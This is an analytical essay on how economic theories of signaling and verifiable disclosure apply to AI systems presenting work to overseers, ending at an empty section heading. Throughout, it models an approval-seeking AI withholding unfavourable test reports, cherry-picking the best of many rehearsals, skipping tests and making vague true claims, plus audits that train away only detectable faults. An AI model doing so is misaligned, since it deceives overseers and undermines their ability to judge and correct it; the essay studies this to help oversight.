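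Among the AI-assisted papers, complex prose therefore lowers the estimate of quality, as in the last row of the first section's table. The cause is less clear. Authors with strong results may rewrite more of the AI's text, so that the most ornate papers are the ones that got the least attention. Reviewers may also dislike prose that sounds like AI, which would make publication a biased measure of merit. The detection method misses authors who edit heavily, and the comparison can't establish that AI assistance caused the reversal.

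### From people using AI to AI presenting its own work

These studies all concern people who used AI to present themselves or their work. Good writing used to be evidence of ability or care because able or careful people found it easier to produce, and AI narrowed the difference in effort.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models what happens when the gap between able and less able applicants' signaling costs narrows. In a simplified version, looking able is worth 10 to any applicant, and each unit of polish costs an able applicant 1 and a less able one 2. Slightly more than 5 units proves ability, at a cost of about 5 to the able applicant, because a less able applicant would have to spend over 10 to match it. Now suppose a free AI tool does the writing and leaves only some editing, which costs 0.4 per unit for the able applicant and 0.5 for the less able one. Proving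 ability then takes over 20 units and costs the able applicant about 8, even though each unit costs less than before.

If editing cost both applicants 0.5, an able one would have to spend the full 10 and would gain nothing. An AI system that writes up its own plans is close to this extreme, since the same system writes up both the good plan and the bad one. An AI's polish therefore probably conveys even less than the weakened human signals do. The human studies are a poorer guide to how quickly overseers will adjust. Employers on Freelancer.com discounted tailored letters within months, and experienced employers did so most, but a hospital that moves its records once a decade doesn't get that practice.

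### How much a confident answer is worth

Confidence is another part of a good presentation, and stating an answer firmly takes an AI system no more effort than writing "I don't know". Yet a firm answer from one model can be much better evidence than the same answer from another, because models differ in how often they answer when they don't know.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The guess rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Its October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon,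 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The value of an answer depends on these rates and on how often the model knows the right answer. If, for example, each model knows the answers to 50 out of 100 questions, a model with a 59% guess rate gives 50 right answers and 29.5 wrong ones.

| Model | Guess rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions, if it knows half | Chance that a given answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
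| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 29.5 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 25 | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 5.5 | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 96% |

A model always answers when it has the answer and answers at its guess rate when it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is one divided by the guess rate. The ratio is 1.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 25 for Gemini 4 Argon.

This result assumes that the model knows half the answers, but real models know different amounts. Before Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October 2026, the most accurate model in its ranking answered 67% correctly. With a 59% guess rate, a given answer would be 77% likely to be right if the model knew 67% of the answers, but only 42% likely if it knew 30%. A low guess rate doesn't guarantee reliable answers either. A very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest guess rate in the same ranking, at 1%. If such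 a model knew 2% of the answers, a third of the answers it gave would still be wrong.

These figures come from short factual questions, and a model that declines to guess at a date may still be overconfident about a database migration. They also don't separate guesses from errors caused by false information the model learned. But they give an overseer a reason to find out which model and version wrote a confident sentence.

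### Putting a cost back

According to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, Wiles has suggested a small charge for AI-written posts, something like ten cents or a dollar, to deter employers with no real interest in hiring. The charge could work because an employer who means to hire gains more from a post than one who is just curious. A similar charge would not help the head of IT, because her AI system gains the same from acceptance whichever plan it proposes.

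Charging for AI text can also do harm. In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) analyse a market in which workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. A small tax on AI output is clearly beneficial in one case, when the output is useful only as a signal and AI is so cheap that the workers who buy it have stopped making any effort. In other cases the tax also destroys useful output and may push workers who already overwork to do even more. Cetemen and Ozdenoren find similarly mixed effects for watermarks that let employers pay only for human work. An explanation of a migration plan is useful output, so a tax on pages might make the explanation worse for the head of IT without improving the signal.

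A penalty after an audit is more promising, because it can fall mainly on bad plans. Suppose the system earns 1 for each accepted plan and loses a penalty if an audit later finds that the plan failed. If audits find every failure, any penalty above 1 makes a bad plan not worth proposing. The penalty must exceed 10 if audits find one failure in ten, and 100 if they find one in a hundred.

Raising the penalty can make up for weak audits only if auditors catch bad plans more often than they wrongly condemn good ones. If they catch 10% of bad plans and wrongly condemn 2% of good ones, a penalty between 10 and 50 times the gain from proposing a plan deters bad plans and leaves good ones worth proposing. If they catch only 1% of bad plans and still condemn 2% of good ones, any penalty large enough to deter bad plans would also deter good ones.

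Penalties also favour errors that audits miss. Suppose bad plans have one of two faults, and audits catch the first half the time and the second once in a hundred times. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, a plan with the first fault earns the system −4 on average, and a plan with the second earns 0.9. Training on these results would reduce the first fault and leave the second in place, and quality would appear to have improved in the audit reports. A penalty also cannot make a presentation informative about a fault that the system's own analysis does not distinguish from sound work.

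Stakes and legal liability have the same detection problem, because they can improve a plan only if someone could show that the plan caused a loss. An AI system, unlike a contractor, also has no money of its own, so the developer would have to post the bond or pay damages after a failed migration. Either would give the developer a reason to collect outcomes and train on them, but this would affect the plan given to the head of IT only if that training had already happened.

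Track records don't require a formal penalty. Employers on Freelancer.com turned to them when cover letters lost their value, but they were a poor replacement there. Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including platform reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on reputation also makes it harder for capable newcomers to get started. An AI system's track record is most useful when it covers the same model version on similar tasks and someone has checked the outcomes.

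Where no such record exists, the overseer can create a small one. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* highlights Galdin and Silbert's idea of a short trial contract, which lets an employer judge a worker by results. The head of IT could have the system move a copy of one department's records before she decides about the rest. In Vaccari's model, the equivalent is a supervised work trial, which AI can't easily complete for a weak applicant. But more testing can backfire in this model, because a company selling AI assistance may respond by switching from strong applicants to weak ones who want to pass as strong, which leaves employers knowing less than before.

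It may be impossible to test a ten-year strategy in a trial, and an auditor may be unable to trace its failure to the advice. A penalty for bad advice, however large, then has almost no chance of being imposed, and a polished case for a bad strategy remains as easy to make as one for a good strategy.

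## Why would a self-interested presenter reveal bad news?

Penalties and track records work only if someone eventually learns how the plan turned out. Economists have also studied sellers who face no penalty for a bad product and will never see the buyer again, but who cannot say anything false. These sellers can still keep quiet about bad news, but in the basic theory the buyer ends up knowing everything, because she draws conclusions from what the seller leaves out.

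Suppose the hospital has a test server that runs every migration plan on copied records and issues a report grading the plan from 1 to 5. For simplicity, the grade measures the plan's quality exactly, and all five grades are equally likely. The AI system sees the report and can attach it to the proposal or leave it out, but can't alter it. The head of IT knows all this. Her rating of each proposal is her best estimate of the grade, and that rating is the system's reward.

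If the system never attached a report, she would rate every proposal 3, the average grade. A system with a 5 could gain two points by attaching its report, and a system with a 4 could gain one. Once the 4s and 5s come with reports, a proposal without one must have a grade of 1, 2 or 3, so she rates it 2. Now a system with a 3 gains by attaching its report. That leaves the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so a system with a 2 attaches its report too.

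| Grades that come without a report | Her rating of a proposal without a report | Grades that would gain from attaching one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

A system with a 1 gets a rating of 1 whether or not it attaches the report. The head of IT therefore knows the grade of every plan, including those that arrive without a report. The rounds in the table are steps in her reasoning, so she can work through them before the first plan arrives and rate any plan without a report at 1 from the start.

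Economists call this chain of reasoning unraveling. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, noted that sellers of above-average products do badly when buyers pay for average quality. These sellers may leave the market or have their quality certified. If they certify, the market "unravels from the top down". Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, reached an early version of the result, which Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, extended to a seller with no competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved it for a salesman who can be as vague as he likes.

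### The general argument

When the overseer can't tell a group of plans apart, she estimates the quality of each as the group's average. If the plans differ in quality, the best one is better than that average, so its presenter gains by showing how good it is. Plans can therefore remain indistinguishable to her only if they are equally good.

Vague statements don't help the presenter either. In Grossman's example, a seller offers closed boxes that can each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in a box and can't lie about it, but may write "at least six apples" on the label. A buyer should conclude that the box contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and got a higher price. If the label is blank, she should assume the box is empty.

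Milgrom shows that, in equilibrium, the buyer gives every statement this worst-case reading, taking it to mean the least favourable thing that would make it true. If a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she assumes that it only meets it. Likewise, if the AI system were to prove to the head of IT that its plan's grade was "either 2 or 5" without showing which, she should assume a 2, since a system whose plan had earned a 5 would have shown the 5.

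In Milgrom's proof, the salesman can always reveal exactly what he knows, so he never makes a statement that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product's quality than full disclosure would. No product is therefore underrated. A buyer who draws correct conclusions is right on average, so if she underrates no product, she can't overrate any either, and every estimate must be correct.

The same proof works with the hospital's grades. With 500 plans, 100 at each grade, the ratings have to average 3. If vague wording raised the rating of plans graded 2 to 2.5, some other plans would have to be rated below their grade, and the system could have prevented that by attaching their reports.

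In one other possible outcome, the buyer has resolved to ignore everything the salesman tells her, so he has no reason to be precise. Neither could gain by changing course alone, but Milgrom rules this outcome out with a stricter requirement, that the buyer act in her own interest on whatever report she receives, including one she didn't expect.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, distinguish two parts of the classical result. The first is that full disclosure is an equilibrium, because an overseer who assumes the worst about anything withheld makes hiding it unprofitable. The second is that no other equilibrium exists, because whenever presenters with options of different quality look the same to the overseer, at least one of them would prefer to reveal its option's quality. The second claim is stronger and fails more easily.

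### How the desire for approval produces disclosure

If a system is rewarded only for higher ratings and can make only claims that the overseer can't check, the overseer learns nothing from its presentation. If the same system presents reports that it can't alter, the overseer learns the plan's exact quality. Every plan with a grade of 5 then looks like a 5, and no other plan does, so the likelihood ratio for that presentation is infinite.

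In fact, the presenter discloses the report because it wants approval. If it got the same reward for every rating, it would have no reason to attach a report with a 4 or a 2. Under these assumptions, the presenter doesn't need to share the hospital's goals, as long as it can't fake the evidence and it gains whenever the head of IT thinks better of its plan.

The system doesn't have to work through the argument, either. Suppose the people who rate its proposals during training give a 1 to any proposal without a report. Attaching a report with a 2 then earns a higher rating than leaving it out, so training makes the system more likely to attach it. If the raters instead give a 3 to proposals without a report, the same training teaches the system to leave out reports with a 2. The frank paragraph about old-format records disappeared in the same way.

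Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, a government needs to forbid lying but gains nothing by also forcing sellers to disclose. He advised readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution", because the theorem fails when disclosure is costly. Similarly, a developer who could guarantee that an AI system's statements were true would not need to list everything the system must report, but only if all the theorem's assumptions held.

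### What each assumption does

**The evidence is verifiable.** This stops a plan with a grade of 1 from passing as a 5. If the AI system typed the grade into the proposal itself, it could type a 5 every time. The evidence also has to be detailed enough. If the server issued only a certificate for plans with a grade of 3 or more, the system would attach it to all the 3s, 4s and 5s, and the head of IT would rate them all 4. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, calls the classical assumption full verifiability, meaning that the presenter can prove any true statement about the quality. Some weaker versions may be enough. Escudé (2023) finds that the receiver still learns everything the presenter discovered when the presenter gathers information in secret and can misreport it only within limits.

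**The argument assumes that disclosure is free.** The last steps of the unraveling depend on small gains. When only the 1s and 2s remain silent, a system with a 2 gains half a point by attaching its report. If it lost 0.6 points by doing so, the 1s and 2s would stay silent together. The effort of understanding the evidence can have the same effect. Grossman mentions a doctor who has done important research on ulcers but would have to give the patient four years of medical training to explain it.

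**The overseer knows that the presenter is informed.** If the rehearsal sometimes failed to run, a report might be missing for an innocent reason, and the head of IT could no longer treat a missing report as a 1. Milgrom acknowledges that the theorem needs an extreme form of this assumption, in which the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". The overseer also has to know what to ask about. Grossman notes that a house can have so many possible defects that a buyer may not know where to begin. The head of IT knows that a rehearsal report exists and will notice if it is missing, but she may never have heard of the old-format records.

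**The presenter always prefers a higher estimate.** A presenter whose plan is the best of those that would go undisclosed therefore has a reason to reveal its quality. In an example from Wu, which also uses qualities from 1 to 5, the presenter instead wants the estimate to be as close to 3 as possible. If the true quality is 1 or 5, it can prove that the quality is "either 1 or 5", which leads to an estimate of 3 when the two are equally likely. It has no reason to be more precise. Ali and colleagues study shoppers who could prove to a seller how much a product is worth to them. A shopper who did so would be charged that amount, so in their model outcomes range from full disclosure to none.

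**The overseer's response rises smoothly with her estimate.** Milgrom's buyer can purchase any quantity, so each improvement in her opinion brings the salesman a little more commission. The head of IT, however, may only be able to accept or refuse a plan. Suppose she accepts any plan that she expects to be worth at least 3. If every proposal comes without a report, she expects each to be worth 3 and accepts them all. A system with a plan worth 5 then gains nothing by attaching its report, so the unraveling doesn't start.

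In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2022) analyse such choices and find that the same situation can support full disclosure, substantial withholding, and outcomes in between. Full disclosure is still possible if the overseer assumes the worst. If the head of IT treats a missing report as a 1, the system must attach the report to get a plan with a 3, 4 or 5 accepted, and she rejects all other plans. The outcome of a yes-or-no decision therefore depends on how she interprets a missing report, whereas with a rating scale, correct reasoning alone leads to full disclosure.

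Wu proves that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome for a broad class of overseers, those who can choose any response within a range and get diminishing returns from raising it. The result assumes that the presenter can prove any true statement and always gains from a higher response.

**The overseer is sceptical.** Suppose the head of IT drew no conclusion from a missing report and kept giving proposals without one a 3. The system would attach the 4s and 5s and leave out the 1s and 2s, and she would overrate every bad plan. Being sceptical here means asking what is missing, even though she believes every report she sees. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime than some of its competitors. A sceptical customer would suspect that the competitors he left off the chart are cheaper.

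Grossman emphasises that the buyer doesn't need any experience with the seller to reason this way. She only has to ask which sellers would have gained by telling her more. Her pessimism is accurate in equilibrium, because the plans that come without a report are the worst ones. Experiments can test whether people reason like this in practice.

### Which AI outputs can an overseer verify?

Grossman counts a claim as verifiable if a third party could easily settle whether it is true. Claims about the number of oranges in a box or the weight of a diamond are verifiable. A promise that a product will "make the buyer happy" is not, and neither is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, partly because nobody has said what "best" means. An AI system's output usually contains both kinds of claims.

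| What the AI system presents | How someone can check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof in a formal language | Run a proof checker, a program that accepts only valid steps | Whether the formal statement means what the overseer thinks it means |
| Code | Run a set of tests | How the code behaves in cases the tests don't cover |
| A quotation | Look it up in the source | Whether the surrounding text changes its meaning |
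| The result of an experiment | Rerun it with the same method and data | Whether other experiments, which the system didn't mention, went differently |
| A prediction about the next ten years | Wait ten years | Whether the advice caused what happened |
| The system's reasons for its advice | No direct check | Whether the stated reasons influenced the advice at all |

A proof checker removes the problem of Grossman's doctor. The overseer can know that a thousand-page proof is valid without understanding it, because the program checks every step. Tests do something similar for code, though less completely. For proofs and code, an AI system can offer verifiable evidence that few human experts could have offered at a reasonable cost.

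The check has to be independent of the presenter. If the system writes "all 400 tests passed", the sentence is an unverified claim until the head of IT runs the tests on her own server or sees a record that the system couldn't have edited. Similarly, someone has to open the source to tell an invented quotation from a real one. The head of IT doesn't have to check everything before she decides, provided that the presenter would lose more than it gained by making a false statement. In Grossman's example, the buyer can return the diamond if it weighs less than the seller guaranteed.

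Claims about long-run effects often contain parts that she can check now. She cannot verify that a database will serve the hospital well for ten years, but she can confirm that the supplier has signed a ten-year support contract and test whether the database copes with twice the current load. If both checks succeed, the prediction is more plausible, though still unproven.

An AI system's account of its own reasons is harder to break down in this way. Suppose it writes that it chose the second weekend in March because the hospital admits the fewest patients then. The admission figures are easy to look up and may be correct, but they don't show that the system chose the weekend for that reason. Its explanation is more text from the same model, shaped by the same training for approval. A server log records what the server did, but there is no comparable record of why the model preferred one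 plan to another.

These differences also determine what the head of IT can conclude when the system leaves something out. A missing test report is evidence against a plan if the system could easily have run the test and a good plan would have passed, but a missing proof that the plan will still look wise in ten years is not, because even the best possible plan would lack it. If she marked down every proposal for lacking such proof, she would lower all her estimates without learning which plans were better.

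### When only the outcome can be checked

Grossman extends the argument to products whose quality nobody can demonstrate in advance but whose failure is easy to recognise. A warranty can then replace the missing evidence. Suppose a developer sells the hospital a complete migration, which is worth $100,000 if all the records arrive and $40,000 if some are lost. A full warranty pays the hospital $60,000 if records are lost. The hospital gets $100,000 of value either way, so it can pay just under $100,000 without knowing how good the plan is.

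Suppose a good plan fails 10% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time. With the full warranty, the developer keeps about $94,000 on average if the plan is good and about $70,000 if it is bad. Now suppose a developer offers only a half warranty, which pays $30,000, at a price of $90,000. The developer would keep $87,000 on average with a good plan, which is less than with the full warranty, and $75,000 with a bad plan, which is more. The hospital should therefore conclude that the plan is bad. A bad plan with a half warranty is worth $85,000 on average to the hospital, so it should refuse to pay $90,000.

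An incomplete warranty thus counts against the seller, just as a missing report does. Grossman's basic argument assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of failure, but the hospital's staff might cause one by unplugging the wrong server. Even allowing for such problems, he was surprised that sellers don't offer warranties more often. For example, doctors don't usually sell their patients health insurance, and burglar alarm companies don't insure their customers against theft.

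## What can a truthful presenter still leave out?

If the AI system never states anything false and the head of IT draws the right conclusion from every missing report, then in the basic theory she learns the exact quality of every plan. But she may not if attaching a report has some disadvantage for the system, if the system may have no report to attach, if it can choose among several reports, or if she can only accept or refuse a plan. A bad plan can then look better than it is, although an attractive presentation usually still rules out some levels of quality.

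We can measure how much stays hidden by assuming that a plan's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The system's reward is again the head of IT's rating, which is her best estimate of the plan's quality, so she gives 0.5 to a plan she knows nothing about.

### Evidence that costs something to show

Training can accidentally penalize a system for providing evidence. If raters mark down long proposals, a system that attaches a twenty-page rehearsal report loses some reward, say 0.1. A system whose plan is worth 0.9 will still attach the report, because its rating would be much lower without it. A system whose plan is worth 0.05 will leave the report out, because the penalty would be larger than the rating the report earned.

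Let T be the quality at which the system does equally well with or without a report. If it includes the report, it earns T − 0.1. If it leaves the report out, it earns her rating for plans without one. Only plans below T lack a report, so that rating is their average quality, T/2. The two amounts are equal when T is 0.2, so the system leaves out the report for every plan worth less than 0.2, and she rates each of those plans at 0.1.

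Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and a 1983 paper by Robert Verrecchia added such costs to the theory. Smith derives the general condition behind the calculation in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. If the cost were 0.2, systems would hide everything below 0.4, and if it were 0.5, no system would attach anything.

At a cost of 0.1, the head of IT loses little. If a report is attached, she still learns the plan's exact quality, and if it's missing, she can infer that the plan is in the bottom fifth. She can't tell a plan worth 0.02 from one worth 0.18, but she would probably refuse both.

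She loses more if the evidence is less precise. Suppose a rougher rehearsal can only move her estimate to between 0.25 and 0.75. At the same cost of 0.1, the system would then leave out the worst 40% of its reports instead of the worst 20%, because it gains less from a good report. According to Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia proved a similar result in 1990, that a firm withholds less of its information when that information is more precise.

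A small disclosure cost doesn't always lead a presenter to withhold something. With the server's five grades, the system would still have attached a report with a 2 at a cost of 0.4 points. Bertomeu's *Truthful Communication Prior to a Sale* shows more generally that disclosure costs are neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent unraveling.

The cost also has to fall on the presenter, because the system has no reason to hide the result if only the hospital pays.

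In these examples, a presenter loses no more by showing one report than by showing another. According to Smith, critics often object to this assumption because a company may lose the most by revealing its best news. News of strong demand for a product, for instance, may attract competitors. In a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer, a firm may therefore disclose only news that is moderately good. A developer might similarly withhold an AI system's best results if they would help a rival copy the method. The head of IT could then no longer assume that every plan without a report was poor.

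Presenters that give up some reward each time they disclose are worse off on average. Because the head of IT is right on average, her ratings average 0.5 whatever the system reveals. If the system attaches reports to 80% of plans and each report reduces its reward by 0.1, its average reward falls to 0.42. Smith notes that a firm in this position would like to commit to never disclosing anything. Without that commitment, it would still disclose whenever it had good news. Jovanovic concluded that sellers disclose more than is best for society, but cautioned that this result may depend on his assumption that nobody can misrepresent the facts.

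### When the presenter may not know

Costs can't explain every missing report. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers are reluctant to publish information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. His explanation was that investors can't be sure a manager has any such information. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the same idea.

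An AI system that may or may not have checked its work is in a similar position. A coding assistant that submits a program without test results may have run no tests, or may have run them and seen failures. The theory assumes that the overseer can verify any test result she receives but can't verify the statement "I ran no tests", so that statement has the same effect as silence.

Suppose the system has rehearsal reports for 50 of 100 migration plans. If the head of IT rated every proposal without a report at 0.5, the system would leave out the 25 reports below 0.5. The 50 untested plans average 0.5 and the 25 with hidden reports average 0.25, so the 75 proposals without reports would average 0.417. When she lowers her rating to 0.417, the system gains by attaching any report between 0.417 and 0.5. When she recalculates, her rating falls to 0.414 and stays there. The untested plans keep the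 average up, so her rating never falls to that of the worst plan.

In general, let q be the chance that the system has a report. Untested plans are a fraction 1 − q of the total and average 0.5. Hidden ones are a fraction qT and average T/2. At the cut-off, the system gets the same rating with or without its report, so T must equal the average of the two groups together:

T = [(1 − q)/2 + qT²/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

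The solution is T = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance that the system has a report | Reports it leaves out | Share of proposals without a report that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 90% |

An attached report still shows a plan's exact quality. When no report is attached, the head of IT's rating is right on average, but too high for some plans and too low for others. Suppose the system has a report nine times in ten. The plans whose reports it withholds have an average quality of 0.12, and the plans it had no chance to test average 0.5, but she rates them all 0.24.

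These figures also show why circumstances matter when a report is missing. If the system had an hour to prepare its proposal, it may well not have run the rehearsal. If it had a week and a free server, it probably did, so the missing report is stronger evidence of a bad result. A log showing whether the rehearsal had run would remove the doubt, and the system would again have to reveal all but the worst results.

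In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) prove that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when only the presenter knows whether it is informed. They also find that a manager who only wants a high share price withholds the worst news and publishes moderately bad news, while a manager whose interests are close to the investors' does the reverse.

Suppose the AI system wants the head of IT's estimate to be exactly 0.1 above the truth, and it has a report half the time. In equilibrium, she rates a plan without a report at 0.48, and the system withholds only reports that show a value between 0.28 and 0.48. If a plan is worth 0.40, withholding the report makes her overrate it by 0.08, which is close to the 0.1 the system wants. If a plan is worth 0.10, withholding the report would make her overrate it by 0.38, so the system prefers to attach it. An overseer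 who later gets access to the withheld reports could therefore learn something about the system's aims from the values they show.

Sometimes the overseer can tell afterwards that a presenter withheld something. Jung and Kwon suggest that investors can infer this when they discover bad news on their own and the manager then publishes information showing that things are better than they feared. Suppose the system has left out a report of 0.35 because proposals without reports are rated 0.41. The hospital's engineers then find a fault in the old database, and the head of IT lowers her rating to 0.2. The system now gains by producing the report, but its date may show how long the system had it.

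Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug companies, whose investors may not know when trial results arrive. It suits earnings forecasts less well, because a company almost always knows something about its own earnings. Managers also publish bad news more often than these models predict, possibly to protect their reputation or avoid lawsuits. An AI system has these motives only if it acquires them in training.

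### Choosing not to look

These calculations assume that chance determines whether the system has a report, but often the system chooses whether to test. Suppose the head of IT can see whether it ran the rehearsal. If it didn't, it knows no more about the plan's quality than she does, so she has no reason to think the plan is worse than average and rates it 0.5. If the system always ran the rehearsal, her ratings of its plans would also average 0.5. Testing doesn't raise its average rating, so the system will skip the test if it takes even a little effort, and she will learn nothing about any plan.

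If the system can test a proposal in secret, it can hide a bad result. Whether it runs the test depends on whether she expects it to. Suppose testing reduces the system's reward by 0.2. If she expects no test, she rates a proposal without a report at 0.5. A secret test would then raise her rating by only 0.125 on average, because it helps only when the result is above 0.5, so the system doesn't test. If she expects a test every time, she rates a proposal without a report at 0. Testing then raises her average rating from 0 to 0.5, which is more than the 0.2 the system loses by testing.

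Both outcomes are equilibria. An overseer who regularly excuses missing tests may end up with a system that never tests its plans and so has no bad results to hide. A confident proposal from that system is no evidence that the plan works.

### Picking the best evidence

An AI system can also run the rehearsal many times and show only the best result. Suppose the results depend on luck and are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The average result is then 0.5, but the best of ten averages 10/11, or about 0.91. The head of IT receives an authentic report in which every number is correct. But without knowing about the other nine rehearsals, the head of IT may be impressed by a score of 0.91, which is ordinary for the best of ten.

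A report can contain no false statements and still be almost worthless as evidence if it leaves out some results. Suppose a good plan passes each rehearsal 90% of the time and a bad one passes 50% of the time. If the system runs one rehearsal and shows a pass, a good plan is 1.8 times as likely as a bad one to produce that result. If it runs ten and shows only one that passed, this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.001, because even a bad plan almost always passes at least once.

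The head of IT can solve much of this problem if she knows how many rehearsals the system ran and has time to read all the reports. If she knows it ran ten, a system with eight passes will show all eight, and she will count the other two as failures. A good plan is about 4.4 times as likely as a bad one to pass exactly eight of ten rehearsals.

The overseer often has time to review only a small part of the evidence. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, model a seller who can show a buyer only one of a product's two attributes. Suppose each attribute is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the buyer, and she values the product at their sum. If the seller picks an attribute at random and it turns out to be worth 0.8, she adds the average of 0.5 for the other and estimates 1.3. If she knows he always shows the better attribute, she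 infers that the other is worth less than 0.8, so she adds the average of 0.4 and estimates 1.2.

The seller's selection can help this buyer. In the example, a random attribute accounts for half of the variation in the product's total value. The better attribute accounts for three quarters, because it also puts an upper limit on the hidden one. Hoffmann and colleagues find that a selected attribute is more informative than a random one for a broad class of common distributions. But a buyer who doesn't allow for selection would value these products at 1.17 on average, when their average value is 1.

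When buyers allow for selection, the seller may be better off not selecting. But if buyers expected a random attribute, he would gain by secretly choosing the better one, so a promise not to select isn't credible on its own.

Whether the best result is useful also depends on what limits the results. Suppose the hospital measures how fast the new database can run, and each test gives a figure anywhere between 0 and the database's true capacity. If she knows there were ten tests, the best result is excellent evidence of the capacity, because no test can exceed it. She can multiply that result by 1.1, and her estimate will typically be off by about 9% of the true capacity. With a single test, her best rule would be to double the result, and her estimate would typically be off by 58%.

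Suppose instead that a plan's quality is its performance on its worst night, and each rehearsal scores between that level and 1. The best score from ten rehearsals averages 0.93 for a plan with a quality of 0.2 and 0.96 for a plan with a quality of 0.6. A presenter seeking approval will show this best score, which hardly distinguishes the two plans, even though the worst score would distinguish them well.

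If the overseer doesn't know how many tests the presenter could have run, she may be unable to correct for selection. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) consider a presenter that publishes one experiment and may then run others in private. If everyone knows that the presenter can run at most three more, it can prove it is hiding nothing by running all three and showing the results. These experiments can be uninformative, since their only purpose is to use up the presenter's capacity. If nobody else knows the limit, the presenter can't prove in this way that it has shown everything.

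Drug companies face a similar problem. They register some trials with the US Food and Drug Administration in advance, but can run others after a drug's approval without registering them. They sometimes hide or delay the results, although the law requires them to report every trial. Dai and colleagues cite a study that found companies and other sponsors reported only 40.9% of the trials due in 2018 and 2019 within the one-year limit. They also mention Merck, which delayed releasing data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

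An AI system can usually repeat a test with less effort than a drug company or a contractor can, so the overseer has more reason to ask how many times the system ran the test. She could learn this from a complete log of the server's runs, or from the system's own count, but only if she could check that count.

A model in *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) shows that selection can make communication much less accurate even when the presenter mostly wants to inform and has only a small desire to persuade. In an experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, people playing researchers could manipulate which sample an evaluator saw, and they did so largely as theory predicts. The evaluators departed from the theory, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

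### When the overseer can only say yes or no

Unraveling may never start if the head of IT can only accept or refuse a plan, but the system may still have a reason to reveal something. Suppose the system earns 1 whenever she accepts, and a plan's net value to the hospital, compared with keeping the old database, is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 0.5. The average is −0.25, so she refuses without further information.

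If she knew each plan's exact value, she would accept only the one third of plans worth more than 0. The system can get more plans accepted without lying. Whenever a plan is worth at least −0.5, the system says "at least −0.5" and attaches proof. These plans range from −0.5 to 0.5 and average 0, so she has no reason to refuse them, and she now accepts two thirds of all plans. (If she needs a positive reason to accept, the system can say "at least −0.49" instead.)

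No presenter gains by changing its behaviour. If its plan is worth less than −0.5, it can't truthfully make the statement. If its plan is worth more, she already accepts it, so the presenter would gain nothing from a more precise statement.

The statement is still informative, because it accompanies every plan worth having and only half of the rest. It raises the chance that a plan is worth having from one third to one half. But it is useless for her decision, because the plans she accepts gain the hospital nothing on average, and she would do equally well by refusing every plan. With full disclosure, the hospital would gain 8.3 points per hundred plans, counting a net value of 1 as one point.

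Titova (2022), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, analyses decisions of this kind and shows that the overseer may accept a bad plan but never rejects a good one. A presenter with a plan worth accepting can always get it accepted by revealing everything.

Titova also shows that the same game has a full-disclosure equilibrium, in which a sceptical overseer takes "at least −0.5" to mean −0.5 and refuses. Every cut-off between −0.5 and 0 also gives an equilibrium.

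She loses very little by being this sceptical here. If the system is using the lowest cut-off, the plans that fit its statement are worth 0 on average, so she does no worse on average by refusing them all.

Adding a third choice doesn't restore full disclosure. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) study decisions with any finite number of options. One of their examples fits the hospital if the head of IT can refuse a plan, run a pilot or approve the full migration. Quality again runs from 0 to 1. She refuses if her estimate of quality is below 1/3 and approves the full migration if it is at least 2/3. The system earns 1 for a pilot and 3 for a full migration.

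In the equilibrium that is best for the system, it can get a full migration for plans worth more than 0.44 and for plans worth between 0.17 and 0.23. It proves only that the plan is in one of these two ranges. Plans in the two ranges together average 2/3, which is just enough to justify a full migration. Plans worth between 0.23 and 0.44 get a pilot. A plan worth 0.2 therefore gets a more favourable decision than one worth 0.4, even though the head of IT reasons correctly.

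### Choosing the test before knowing the answer

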